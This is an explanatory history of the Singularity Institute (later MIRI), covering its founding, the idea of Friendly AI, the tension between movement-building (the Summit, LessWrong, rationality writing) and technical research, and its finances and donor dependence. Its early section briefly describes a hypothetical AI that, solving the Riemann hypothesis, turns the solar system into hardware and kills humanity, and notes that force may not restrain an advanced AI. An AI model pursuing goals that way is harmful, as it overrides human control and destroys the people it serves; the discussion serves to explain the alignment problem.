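# Movement-building, technical research and donor expectations at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI)

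## The Singularity Institute and its two kinds of work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute kept that name until January 2013. The founders used "singularity" to mean the upheaval they expected once machines became smarter than people.

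From its first years, the institute's staff tried both to work out how to make such a machine safe and to gather people and money for the cause. They could seldom afford to do both properly, so the institute's leaders had to decide which came first, and donors had opinions about that choice.

### The founding and the idea of Friendly AI

Yudkowsky dated the institute's creation to July 2000 in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), his early sketch of a route to superhuman AI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, gives the day as 27 July, while *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, gives 22 July. The chronology, which has references for most of its entries, is the safer source.

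The founders meant to build an AI, and from 2000 to 2006 the institute stated its purpose on its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It gained charitable status in 2001. Yudkowsky's announcement, which survives as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described the long-term plan to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond human level.

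Both the hope and the danger came from the idea that an AI good at designing AI can improve its own design. The improved version would be better at making further improvements, so the system might pass from roughly human ability to something far greater in a short time. In the overview chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used the title phrase for this whole process. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already listed reasons to expect it to be fast, including that an AI can add hardware to itself and that transistors work much faster than neurons. If he was right, the finished system's goals would determine what happened to everyone, for good or ill. He wrote that the stake was "simply, the future of humanity".

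Yudkowsky had not always seen superintelligence as a danger. According to Timelines, he came to realise between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute had set out to build one, and now faced the harder problem of making sure it had the right goals.

"Friendly AI" was the name for a solution, which Yudkowsky defined as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves the mechanism open; he explicitly did not mean a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It rules out most easy solutions because it applies to every system past that threshold, however far past. A designer cannot rely on the AI being too unintelligent to get round a rule, or on its believing something false, because both safeguards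 would fail as the AI became more capable. A cautious designer also assumes that nobody will be able to restrain the AI by force.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Without malice, it converts the entire solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Readers see at once that the AI has behaved badly because they have a great deal of intricate knowledge about what people care about, which the AI lacks. He hoped that an AI could be built to understand all of that knowledge, in which case its designers might not have to trade usefulness against safety.

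A shorter version for lay readers, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website. It describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". Researchers now usually call the problem of building such an AI "AI alignment".

### Movement-building and object-level research

At the institute, object-level research meant work on the theory of Friendly AI, such as how a system that rewrites its own code could keep its original goals through every revision. Movement-building meant increasing the people, money and goodwill available to the cause, mainly through the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference that began in 2006, and LessWrong, an online community for people who want to reason better. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports about 1,000 attendees at the Summit and over 100,000 visitors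 a month to LessWrong. The institute also ran courses in rationality, which it spun off in 2012 as a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

Both kinds of work go back to the beginning. In the 2001 notice carried by the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Emerson (2004) described it as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research" in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, a bulletin for supporters. The official purpose changed later. According to Timelines, the institute's tax filings mentioned only building an AI until 2007, when it added the aim of fostering a research community. In 2010 it added the much wider aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general.

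Much of the institute's work fell between technical research and movement-building, and its own leaders had trouble classifying it. The 2011 plan had one strategy for solving research problems and another for mobilising "human capital and other resources". It placed recruiting visits to universities and mathematics competitions under the first and academic papers under the second. The planners reasoned that published research would advance the mission directly and also make the institute more credible, which would attract money and better researchers. But by that reasoning, nearly anything the institute did well could go under either strategy.

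A list of open problems can serve both research and recruitment. Writing one requires finding out what is unknown and stating it precisely enough for a stranger to attempt it, which may be a large part of the research in a field without textbooks. The list can also attract mathematicians by showing them that there are problems to work on. The planners seem to have recognized this connection, because they put "clarify the open problems" first under research and recruiting people to solve them second.

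A survey chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon further illustrates the difference between the two kinds of work. It discusses how likely an intelligence explosion is and what would follow from one. It doesn't explain how to build a Friendly AI, but it puts the argument in a form that academics can criticise and donors can hand to sceptical friends. Staff spoke openly about using academic publication for outreach. In a February 2011 interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, they said two colleagues were trying to get the group's ideas into academic venues, wherever they might fit, in order "to improve our prestige and engagement with the broader intellectual community" (notes hosted by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, 2011).

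Perhaps the most useful test is whether a piece of work would still be worth doing if nobody joined or gave money because of it. The theorem passes this test and the Summit, on the whole, fails it, although the planners credited the Summit with sometimes bringing in new researchers. The list of open problems passes if the people already at the institute go on to use it, so its category depends on whether they do.

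In July 2012, Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's executive director, wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that supporters were "anxious to see a shift from movement-building work to FAI [Friendly AI] research". A reader asked how he distinguished the two.

### Why the choice is hard

The case for building the movement first is that recruiting can add more research time than it uses. A researcher who spends a year recruiting two equally good colleagues loses one year of work and gains two for every year they stay. When the problem is large and the deadline is unknown but probably decades away, starting with a handful of people looks foolish.

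The argument for recruiting first will apply equally well next year, when there will be more recruiters to make it. Each postponement can be sensible by itself, and the research may still never start. Yudkowsky's own timetable is a mild example. In April 2003, according to Timelines, he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. In the August 2011 plan, he was still to finish his books on rationality, after which he would "return to Friendly AI research". He had done some theoretical work in between (the plan's list of achievements includes a 2010 paper on decision theory), and the planners had reason to hope that the books would reach the technical people they wanted. Still, the institute's principal theorist had spent much of those eight years writing for potential recruits.

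Doing the research first can fail because too few people work on it. In 2011 the Institute's planners estimated that they would need a sustained $500,000 more in donations to hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme for gifted students. In a team that small, one departure can stop a line of work. It is also hard for outsiders, and sometimes for the team itself, to tell whether work has stalled because the problem is intractable or because too few people are working on it.

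Yet a movement with no research behind it has little to offer the people it attracts. Once they have attended the conference and joined the discussions, they will want to know what to do. Without some results, nobody can tell them, or even say which skills the work requires. Worse, the movement could grow around a mistake. If the founders had gathered thousands of followers in 2000, before Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether intelligence brings morality with it, those followers would have signed up to build a superintelligence on the assumption that it would turn out kind. Finding the error required thinking about the research problem itself, and a small group could change course afterwards more easily than a large one.

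### Why donors matter more here

Most organisations that get this balance wrong soon find out. A company loses customers. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count the nets and the cases of malaria, and recipients can complain if the nets have holes. The institute lacked most of this feedback. It sold little apart from conference tickets, and its intended beneficiaries are everyone who will be alive when advanced AI arrives, many of them not yet born. If the work succeeds, they will notice only that a catastrophe did not happen.

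There was also no agreed measure of interim progress. In 2011 the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI, so donors had no rival to compare it with. GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that people had asked several times what a donation to the institute was worth, but its writer admitted to knowing about the subject only from two blogs and from talking to the institute's president. More expertise did not remove the difficulty. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, its staff wrote, in a passage quoted in Timelines, that they did so "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed".

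This leaves donors as almost the only outsiders whose judgment regularly affects the work. If they stop giving, the work stops, even if they have misjudged it. At the institute, donors also overlapped with the movement. The institute's 2011 plan called the rationality community around LessWrong "a critical source of funding and talent". A director who disappointed that community risked losing both funding and some future researchers.

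### Phases and directors

| Period | Leader | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to early 2004 | No executive director | Theory and design of a self-improving AI |
| March 2004 to early 2009 | Tyler Emerson, executive director | Move to the San Francisco Bay Area; first Singularity Summits |
| February 2009 to 2012 | Michael Vassar, president | LessWrong, the Summits and a visiting fellows programme |
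| November 2011 to June 2015 | Luke Muehlhauser, executive director | CFAR spun off and the Summit sold in 2012; mathematical research from 2013 |
| June 2015 to 2023 | Nate Soares, executive director | Technical research |
| 2023 onwards | Malo Bourgon, chief executive; Nate Soares, president | Policy and public communication, with some research |

Most of the dates up to 2015 come from Timelines. Vassar's and Muehlhauser's dates overlap because they held different posts. Vassar signed the August 2011 plan as president and left in 2012 to found a medical advice company. In a comment on GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser recalled that he had come as an intern in April 2011 and become a research fellow that September. Two months later he was running the institute.

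The handover to Soares was public and friendly. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI’s New Executive Director*, welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, another AI-risk organisation, and noted that Muehlhauser was leaving for a research job at GiveWell. The 2023 change partly formalised how MIRI already worked. MIRI explained that Soares had for years concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon handled much of the daily management, and that Bourgon would now also make more of the decisions. MIRI tried the arrangement from February and made it official in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Executive Committee*, an undated list of members, gives Bourgon's title as chief executive. Soares was still president in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

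## 2000 to 2010: from a small programming team to a community

Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, partly to propose creating the institute. His target date for a working seed AI was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. By 2010 the institute had a well-known conference, a popular website and a programme for visiting fellows, but it had not built an AI, and Yudkowsky was writing mostly about how to think.

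### What the early plan promised

The dates came from Yudkowsky's belief that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of atoms, was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, probably through war. He wanted a smarter-than-human mind to exist before nanotechnology arrived, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe. 2010 was therefore a deadline, and he wrote that it was "not the most likely date" for finishing the project, only the date by which somebody probably had to finish it. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken this for a forecast and expected superhuman AI within ten years.

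At first he planned to spread the work widely, because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software. Businesses would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would pay to improve it. The institute would fund the first prototype and, much later, the final push to a seed AI.

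He dropped most of this within months. In September 2000, according to Timelines, he marked large parts of the document obsolete. In a note at the top, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow the institute to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He wrote that a private research team would design it in three stages, that the institute did not plan to work in open source, and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

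This changed how supporters could help. Under the first version, a programmer anywhere could have contributed code, but a private team had room for only a few exceptional people, and everyone else could send money or spread the word.

Keeping the code private also weakened a safeguard against donors. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a board of funders who had thought the Singularity sounded exciting, but became afraid when the AI was almost ready and began to meddle with its design. His answer was that the engineers could take the public code, leave and start another institute, which is much harder to do with private code. He had also wanted to publish the accounts, including salaries, because he thought people trust an organisation more readily when they can see its finances.

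In his budget, he guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years. One developer would work on a new programming language called Flare while he worked on the core of the AI. He also outlined what larger sums would buy.

| Money available | What the institute would do with it |
|---|---|
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two software projects, with at least two full-time developers and no paid outreach |
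| About $10 million | Full development teams, professional writers, a paid evangelist and conventions |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI itself, supporting research and outreach to the general public |

Programmers came first, and the institute would pay people to persuade others only once it was fairly rich. Until then, recruitment would depend on unpaid writing. Yudkowsky estimated that it took at least 1,000 real readers to produce one person who would help, or perhaps 100 if the audience already liked such ideas. He hoped to reach founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers" through science fiction magazines and Slashdot, a news site for programmers.

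He also theorized that people might not listen because the ideas frightened them. He graded audiences by "future shock level", the most advanced technology with which a person feels comfortable, and advised writers not to ask anyone to jump more than two levels at once. On this theory, a reader who could calmly contemplate superhuman AI was a good prospect, but he said little about whether that reader could reason well about it.

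Yudkowsky described himself as "extremely reluctant" to act as founder because he saw his job as writing the AI.

The institute's first software project, Flare, went badly. The institute formally launched it in July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge, and cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky had called Flare the easiest project on his timeline and said that it was not strictly necessary at the start, but might be worth doing first for the experience and an early success. Supporters waiting for a sign that the institute could deliver software did not get one.

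### From speed to goals

In the 2000 plan, the seed AI was to improve itself to the level where "it can decide what to do next". Yudkowsky could leave that decision to the machine because he then believed that the builder had no reason to hold back, whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, he reasoned, a superintelligence is likely to discover them. If they don't, nothing has any value, and a world in which the AI kills everyone is no worse than this one.

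The first half of the argument fails because knowing a fact does not by itself give a machine a goal. An extremely intelligent AI might work out exactly what people mean by "good", have no motive to bring it about, and pursue something worthless with great skill instead.

Yudkowsky took years to accept this fully. In 2001 he was already writing at length about how to make an AI friendly, but in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he describes his 2001 self as conceding gradually, assigning more and more probability to being mistaken and finding new justifications for the plan he already had. He later told readers to treat anything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person, and to be wary of what he wrote in 2002 and 2003 as well.

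Somebody now had to settle the AI's goals before anyone wrote the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper from about May 2004. Very roughly, he proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

The change also affected whom the institute needed. Almost any competent programmer could help in a race against nanotechnology. But if an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, a programmer who brought it closer without understanding the goals would make things worse. The institute now needed people who could accept the conclusion of an abstract argument even if they disliked it. Its founder had failed to do this himself for about three years, and he appealed for programmers at the end of that period, in April 2003.

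The institute's direct outreach about its own mission may also have put off some of the experts it needed. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post based on conversations with machine-learning researchers, describes one who had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him. This researcher cited an old recruiting page, "So you want to be a seed AI programmer", as the work of a crank. The blogger admitted to first taking it for a parody. One hostile reader is weak evidence, and an appeal can repel professionals while attracting the talented outsiders it was written for. But the page was still hurting the institute's reputation long after its plans had changed.

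Some people at the institute kept writing software. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own company, became director of research in 2007 and led the institute's work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. The institute provided a grant, and Google's Summer of Code paid for eleven interns in the summer of 2008. It was an odd project for an organisation whose founder now thought that goals had to come first. After executive director Tyler Emerson left in 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

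### The Singularity Summit

The institute put paid outreach ahead of the programming team. Within weeks of Emerson's arrival in 2004, it also had an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov. In 2000, Yudkowsky had budgeted for a paid evangelist only once the institute had about $10 million. In early 2006 it was still holding fundraisers for $100,000.

For two years the institute sponsored other groups' events, including the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hope to overcome human limits through technology. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, home to many technology millionaires. It held the first Singularity Summit, its own conference, at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Later summits took place in the Bay Area in 2007 and 2008, New York in October 2009 and San Francisco in August 2010, and most lasted two days.

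The Summit was meant to make the institute more respectable. Famous scientists and inventors would draw an audience and the press, and their presence would suggest that serious people took the institute seriously. Some of the audience would then look up the institute, and a few might donate or offer to work for it. In *The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's history of the period, JoshuaFox (2013) called the Summit the institute's main publicity device and described the speakers as "geek heroes" lending "tacit endorsement".

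The speakers, however, talked about whatever interested them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped to launch the Summit, used "singularity" for accelerating technological progress in general, while Yudkowsky meant an AI that improves itself. JoshuaFox thought the event had always been off-topic for the institute, and a commenter on his post called it bizarre to give the stage to people who did not really agree with its hosts. At the 2009 Summit, a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, skipped the first talks of the second day as "pretty peripheral to the Singularity". The panel that followed was about the future of scientific method, and its moderator asked whether scientists should still be doing science at all when they could devote themselves to achieving AI. Yudkowsky's reasoning since 2003 implied that a general rush to achieve AI was highly undesirable,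 so a newcomer could have left that session believing the opposite of the institute's message.

The institute's ties to its star speakers could also be loose. In a comment on JoshuaFox's post, Muehlhauser said that, as far as he could tell from the minutes, Kurzweil had spent most of his time on the institute's board without knowing he was on it.

But the Summit did reach people whom the institute's writings had not. The philosopher David Chalmers came to it as an outsider and examined the argument for an intelligence explosion one part at a time. Yudkowsky later cited him as an example of a critic who deserves a serious reply. One such scholar may do as much to test the argument as several hundred casual attendees. Chalmers was less useful for filling a research team because he already had a job.

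### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In 2003 Yudkowsky had a book on rationality in mind, and he began to publish it in pieces. That year he published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, which uses Bayes's rule to work out how much new evidence should change a belief. He published another long essay in 2005 and "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" in 2006. In November 2006 he began writing regularly for Overcoming Bias, a group blog. He and the economist Robin Hanson were its main authors, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong.

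He then wrote the essays that readers call the Sequences. *Rationality: Abridged*, a reader's summary, describes them as the product of two years of daily posts. They deal largely with ordinary mistakes in thinking and how to avoid them. The essays served as indirect outreach, spreading ideas that would prepare people for the institute's mission, mostly without arguing for it.

The separation was never complete. In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote on the blog about his own errors about AI, and in November and December he and Hanson argued there over how suddenly an AI might overtake the rest of the world. Readers who had come for advice on clear thinking also encountered the institute's central claim and an able opponent's case against it.

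LessWrong followed in early 2009. Timelines gives February as the start date, while the EA Forum gives early March. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there as a foundation and finished the Sequences in April. Unlike on the blog, anyone could contribute, so the readership could become a community whose members argued with one another and did not depend on one writer's daily output. By 2011 the site had about a hundred times as many monthly visitors as a Summit had attendees.

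The institute wanted LessWrong to produce both donors and researchers. In its list of achievements for 2009, which Timelines quotes, it said that the site introduced readers to the kind of careful thinking needed for "optimal philanthropy" and for the unsolved problems of safe AI. Readers who learned to ask which charity does the most good per dollar might become donors, and those drawn to the unsolved problems might become researchers. In the same list, the institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI being the institute's initials). In February 2010 Yudkowsky began seeking a wider audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which the young wizard thinks like a scientist.

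### The Visiting Fellows

The institute ran a summer internship in 2008. In 2009 it set up the Visiting Fellows programme, through which promising newcomers spent some time working with the staff. The programme gave readers who had finished the Sequences a way to help, and many participants had first heard of the institute through LessWrong.

The institute could now attract people through the essays and try them out in the fellowship. In late 2012, looking back on its first twelve years, the Singularity Institute described the intended result as "a community of support for our mission and a pool of potential researchers". It is easy to gain supporters this way because they can give money or organise meetings without a position at the institute, but researchers need a research group to join, and the fellowship was not one.

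### The case for creating rationalists first

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for the long detour in an essay for the new site, "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes". MinibearRex, a LessWrong user who later reposted the series one essay at a time, dates the original to 29 March 2009. In the book text, which is online as Read the Sequences' *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky writes that after years of getting bogged down he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". (The book has the name MIRI at this point. In 2009 the organisation was still the Singularity Institute.)

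"Recursed" is a programming term for pausing a task to do a smaller one of the same kind, then returning to the first. Yudkowsky had been trying to get people to help with AI. He paused that work to produce the sort of people who could help, intending to return to it afterward.

Put together from this essay and from what he and Muehlhauser said later, the argument runs as follows.

1. The institute needed researchers and donors who understood why an AI with almost the right goals could still be a disaster.
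2. To see this takes more skill in reasoning than most people have. The audience must be able to take very large stakes seriously, compare unlikely outcomes, and give up the comfortable idea that a clever machine will be a kind one.
3. Articles about AI and the future attracted people who were excited by technology, and too few of them had that skill.
4. Good reasoning can be taught in writing, using examples that have nothing to do with AI.
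5. So the institute should teach reasoning first, and present the case about AI to those who had learned.

In a 2011 interview, he described the second step humorously. He said that saving the world through AI research cannot compete with a charity for sick kittens until the audience has learned about things like scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a large number of victims as about a small one.

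His diagnosis in 2000 was different. He had sorted readers by how much strange technology they could tolerate, and those who could tolerate the most were his best prospects. By 2009 he had spent years among such people, and enthusiasm for superintelligence had turned out to be a poor guide to whether someone could think about it.

JoshuaFox doubted the third step. He had come across the institute's website by chance in 2005, found the argument convincing, and assumed that others would too. Muehlhauser answered that many useful people, including JoshuaFox, had come through the writings on AI, "but not enough of them". JoshuaFox then conceded that the rationality work had been much better at bringing in good people, but he still thought it had been a distraction as a strategy for preventing an AI disaster.

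Step four is harder to check, because nobody had compared readers' reasoning before and after. A long series of essays on probability and self-deception will mostly hold readers who already enjoy such subjects, so the Sequences may have attracted good reasoners without producing many. That could still have helped with recruitment, and with less effort than teaching, but Yudkowsky had used the word "creating".

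Another difficulty is that the same person taught the audience to reason and then put the argument to it. Muehlhauser described the plan as gathering people who could see that human values are fragile, and then returning to AI. Agreement with the institute was thus part of how its leaders recognised good thinking. A sceptical outsider would therefore learn less from the community's agreement than from that of someone like Chalmers, who had come to the question in a different way. The argument could still be right, and Hanson's long dissent shows that the community could hear the other side.

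The essay is mainly about a different drawback, which is that most people who learned to reason from LessWrong would support other causes, perhaps atheism or the legalisation of marijuana, and the institute would get nothing back from them directly. Yudkowsky accepted this. "You can't capture all the value you create", he wrote, and if other causes also taught their supporters to think, the institute would get some of the benefit. This required everyone to be willing to stop advertising their own cause for a while, even if it was the best one.

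He supported the point with a remark by the incoming president of "a certain organization", almost certainly Michael Vassar, who had announced himself as the institute's president six weeks earlier. The remark was that the organisation had had little luck with the message that it was the best thing a person could support, while the X-Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for feats of technology, had done very well with rich donors by offering them a cool thing to support. A donor who is told that a cause is the best has reason to ask for proof and to compare it with everything else.

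One reader of MinibearRex's repost objected that people who think their project is the best are rational to say so, and that a rule against criticising other people's projects is just what someone with a bad project would want. The institute was especially open to this complaint because it wanted to teach the public to compare causes dispassionately while asking for a truce on comparisons. Yudkowsky's compromise was to keep such arguments to special forums for people who wanted them. He defended the truce in general on the grounds that people spread their giving over several causes to feel safe, so hearing about one more may increase the total they give.

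### The missing researchers

If the detour worked, the institute should eventually have had more people working on Friendly AI. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalls that within hours of his appointment in November 2011, he invited LessWrong readers to send him questions. In the discussion, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor, pointed out that several years of Yudkowsky's writing had apparently not brought the institute even one full-time Friendly AI researcher. He granted that a few people were almost certainly doing more and better work in the area than they would have done without the Sequences. He asked whether the institute had expected this at the start, and whether the effect was beginning to build on itself or the writing had done about as much as it could.

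Carl Shulman, who worked for the institute, replied without disputing the count. He said that growing numbers of very talented people in mathematics and computer science were interested, and that some had begun doctorates in AI, but that the institute lacked a core team and a research programme for them to join. Yudkowsky would return to AI full time after finishing his book, as the August plan had said, and new people could join him then. Shulman was fairly confident of assembling a competent team, given abundant funding, from people he already knew, including some with doctorates from the best departments or one-in-100,000 results in mathematics contests. He was less sure of assembling a team strong enough to matter compared with the rest of the field, and noted that the Manhattan Project had 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

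There is a case for patience in judging the results of movement-building. A student who discovered Overcoming Bias in 2008 could hardly have finished a doctorate by 2011, and a count of full-time staff leaves out anyone the institute could not afford to hire.

But Shulman's reply also implies that the Institute was short of places for researchers rather than of researchers, and this was largely a result of its strategy. Almost all the theory had come from Yudkowsky, with help from Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford student who worked with him in the summers. Yudkowsky was the natural leader of a research team, but he was busy writing the material that was supposed to recruit it. He was also reluctant to publish work that might help others to build an AI, so interested mathematicians could not see much of the work they would be joining. And his return to the theory was further off than Shulman's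 reply suggested, since he had said earlier in 2011 that after the book he would probably need at least a year to study mathematics first.

Dai noted that Shulman had not answered him directly, and asked the institute to publish the reasons for its major decisions and the measures it used to judge its projects. Without a target set in advance, zero researchers after five years could be read as either failure or steady progress. Dai had asked about research, but Yudkowsky's evidence that the detour was working was about the movement. He said the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

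The closest thing to a success came in decision theory, the technical study of what makes a choice rational. Dai thought LessWrong's discussions of the subject had made real progress, while another participant thought they had mainly clarified the problem. Some of the people the discussions attracted became research associates of the institute. Muehlhauser thought the subject drew interest because people could see results. If he was right, readers became researchers when somebody gave them a piece of the research to do, and few could get one while Yudkowsky was still working on his book.

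## Who paid for the institute, and how donors' expectations act on a charity

Carl Shulman's hopes of assembling a research team depended on abundant funding, which the Singularity Institute had never had. Its income rose from very little in 2002 to nearly $1 million in 2011, and most of the early growth came from a few rich supporters. At the start of 2010 it had enough money to cover three or four months of running costs.

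### Income and spending

In spring 2011 Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who had never given the institute money, was thinking of paying for somebody to attend its rationality camp. He went through its tax filings to find out whether it deserved more than that. *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011) reported a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when the institute seems to have spent money left over from 2007.

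Donations were small at first, and the institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. Donations began to climb in 2006. That winter PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had backed a $100,000 matching drive, a fundraiser in which large donors pledge to match smaller gifts made before a deadline, up to a limit.

The table combines Reinhart's findings with two other sources. The 2009 receipts come from an e-mail to GiveWell from Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, and the 2010 and 2011 figures come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of tax filings.

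| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $323,000 from three large donors, plus other income | Includes $101,577 for the Singularity Summit | Surplus |
| 2009 | $631,794 | Less than in 2008 | Surplus, before a theft of $118,803 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | Surplus of $270,229 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | Deficit of $9,388 |

The institute's spending rose by almost half between 2010 and 2011, while donations fell from $756,002 to $664,211. It still came close to breaking even because its programme income, which until then had come entirely from the Summit, grew from $158,891 to $282,134.

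The institute had a good year in 2009, but the theft nearly ruined it. According to Timelines, Willey, then an intern, discovered that November that a contractor had been embezzling money. The loss came to almost a fifth of the year's receipts. The institute began 2010 with only about $170,000 in net assets, calculated by subtracting the 2010 surplus from its net assets at the end of that year.

Reinhart expected the Summit to lose money but found that its income kept pace with its costs. He thought that it was free to attend until 2008, but Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, was already selling tickets at $50, a price he had kept low to draw a large audience. The 2010 Summit made a surplus, and Reinhart concluded that any benefits from it were "effectively free". He did not count staff time. Willey was executive producer of the Summits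 from 2010 while also running the institute's operations, and a small organisation has few people who can do either job. But Reinhart was right that, by 2010, donors were no longer paying for the conference itself.

### A few large donors

Thiel gave $125,000 of the $323,000 in the table, Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Together they supplied most of the donations for 2007. Reinhart said he "must have been out to lunch" when he predicted that futurism enthusiasts and "small scale rationalists" paid for the institute.

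The institute continued to depend on Thiel. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky of GiveWell that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. On those rough figures, he provided between 36 and 50 per cent of the money.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 donors since 2000 and names the ten largest, each of whom has given at least $500,000. The list includes the Thiel Foundation and two people who became important to the institute around 2010: Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, and Edwin Evans, a businessman who sponsored matching drives in 2009 and 2010.

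### What $500,000 a year bought

The staff told Karnofsky that the institute cost around $500,000 a year to run. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The Visiting Fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, which covered room and board for everyone and a stipend of $1,500 a month for some. The four salaries and the programme would together come to $406,000 a year.

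The 2010 filing has a higher total, $644,669. The staff had probably left out the Summit, since its income covered its costs. Removing the Summit's income of $158,891 and an equal amount of spending lowers the total to about $486,000, close to the staff's figure.

It is harder to tell how much of this went on research. From 2002 to 2005 the answer is clear, because the institute paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. According to the filings, no public funds went into those grants because he was also an officer, so ordinary donors may not have been paying for his research. From 2006 he had a salary, which covered whatever work he was doing. In its 2009 filing, the institute reported spending $83,934 on his completion of the Sequences and his work on turning them into a book. That was roughly his whole salary, so on paper the institute's principal theorist spent the year teaching people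 to reason.

Reinhart first misread this entry as a bonus on top of Yudkowsky's pay. One past donor called it the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute, but withdrew the remark after Yudkowsky explained. The accounts were public, but even sympathetic readers could not easily tell from them what the institute was doing.

A generous count of research spending in early 2011 would include Yudkowsky, Salamon and all the fellows, at $296,000 a year, or almost 60 per cent of the total. A strict count of object-level research would include only part of the fellows' programme, because Yudkowsky was busy with his books and Salamon was working on academic outreach. The fellows were trying to model friendliness mathematically, but were also thinking about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. The staff also valued the programme for other reasons, and told Karnofsky that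 it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations".

### Restricted and withheld gifts

Donors can change a charity's strategy by restricting their gifts, withholding or delaying them, or rewarding the work they can see. Managers may also change strategy because they are afraid of losing donors.

A restricted gift, which the charity may spend only on a named project or purpose, often gives the donor little control, though it looks like the most direct of these methods. Suppose a charity plans to spend $100,000 on research and $100,000 on conferences, and a donor gives it $50,000 for research only. The manager can spend the gift on research and move $50,000 of other money from research to conferences. The charity then spends $150,000 on conferences and still spends $100,000 on research. The restriction raises research spending only if restricted gifts for research exceed what the charity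 would have spent on it anyway.

Even then, a restricted gift has one advantage over a general gift. The charity promises something specific, such as a paper with a title, and the donor can ask to see it a year later.

A donor can withhold money without the charity's agreement, and the effect depends on how badly the charity needs that donor. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik (1978) built a general theory on this idea, known as resource dependence, in *The External Control of Organizations*. They argued that to understand what an organisation does, one should look at who controls the things it needs to survive. An organisation depends more on a supplier when the resource is more important, when the supplier has more freedom to decide who gets it and how they use it, and when there are fewer alternatives. A resource can be important because the organisation uses a lot of it or because it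 can't operate without it. An office may spend little on electricity and still have to close if the supply is cut off.

By these criteria, Thiel had a lot of potential power over the institute. Donations made up 83 per cent of its income in 2010, he gave perhaps a third or more of them, he could stop whenever he liked, and few other rich people took the subject seriously. Someone who gave $50 could also stop at any time, but small donors had power only if they acted together. LessWrong made this easier because they read the same posts and argued about them with each other.

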